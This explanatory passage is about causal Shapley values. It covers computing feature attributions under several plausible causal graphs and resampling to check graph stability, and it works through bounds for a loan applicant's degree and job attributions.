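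When the graph is unknown, a practical option is to compute attributions under a short list of credible graphs. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, cites a 2022 study of social inequality and the spread of COVID-19 that used causal Shapley values with three plausible partial graphs. An analyst could also run a discovery algorithm on many random samples of the data to see which arrows change from sample to sample. Repeating the discovery step can be quick. On the irritable bowel data of Ng and colleagues, the PC algorithm took about a quarter of a second, while computing the attributions took six minutes. Resampling would catch arrows that depend on chance variation, but not errors from a hidden cause that affects every sample.

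Some conclusions hold under every causal graph without cycles, including those with hidden common causes. For the applicant with a degree but no well-paid job, the degree's causal Shapley value is always between 0 and 1/4, and the job's is always between −5/8 and −3/8. The bank can therefore tell her that lacking a well-paid job counted against her, without knowing whether degrees lead to jobs.
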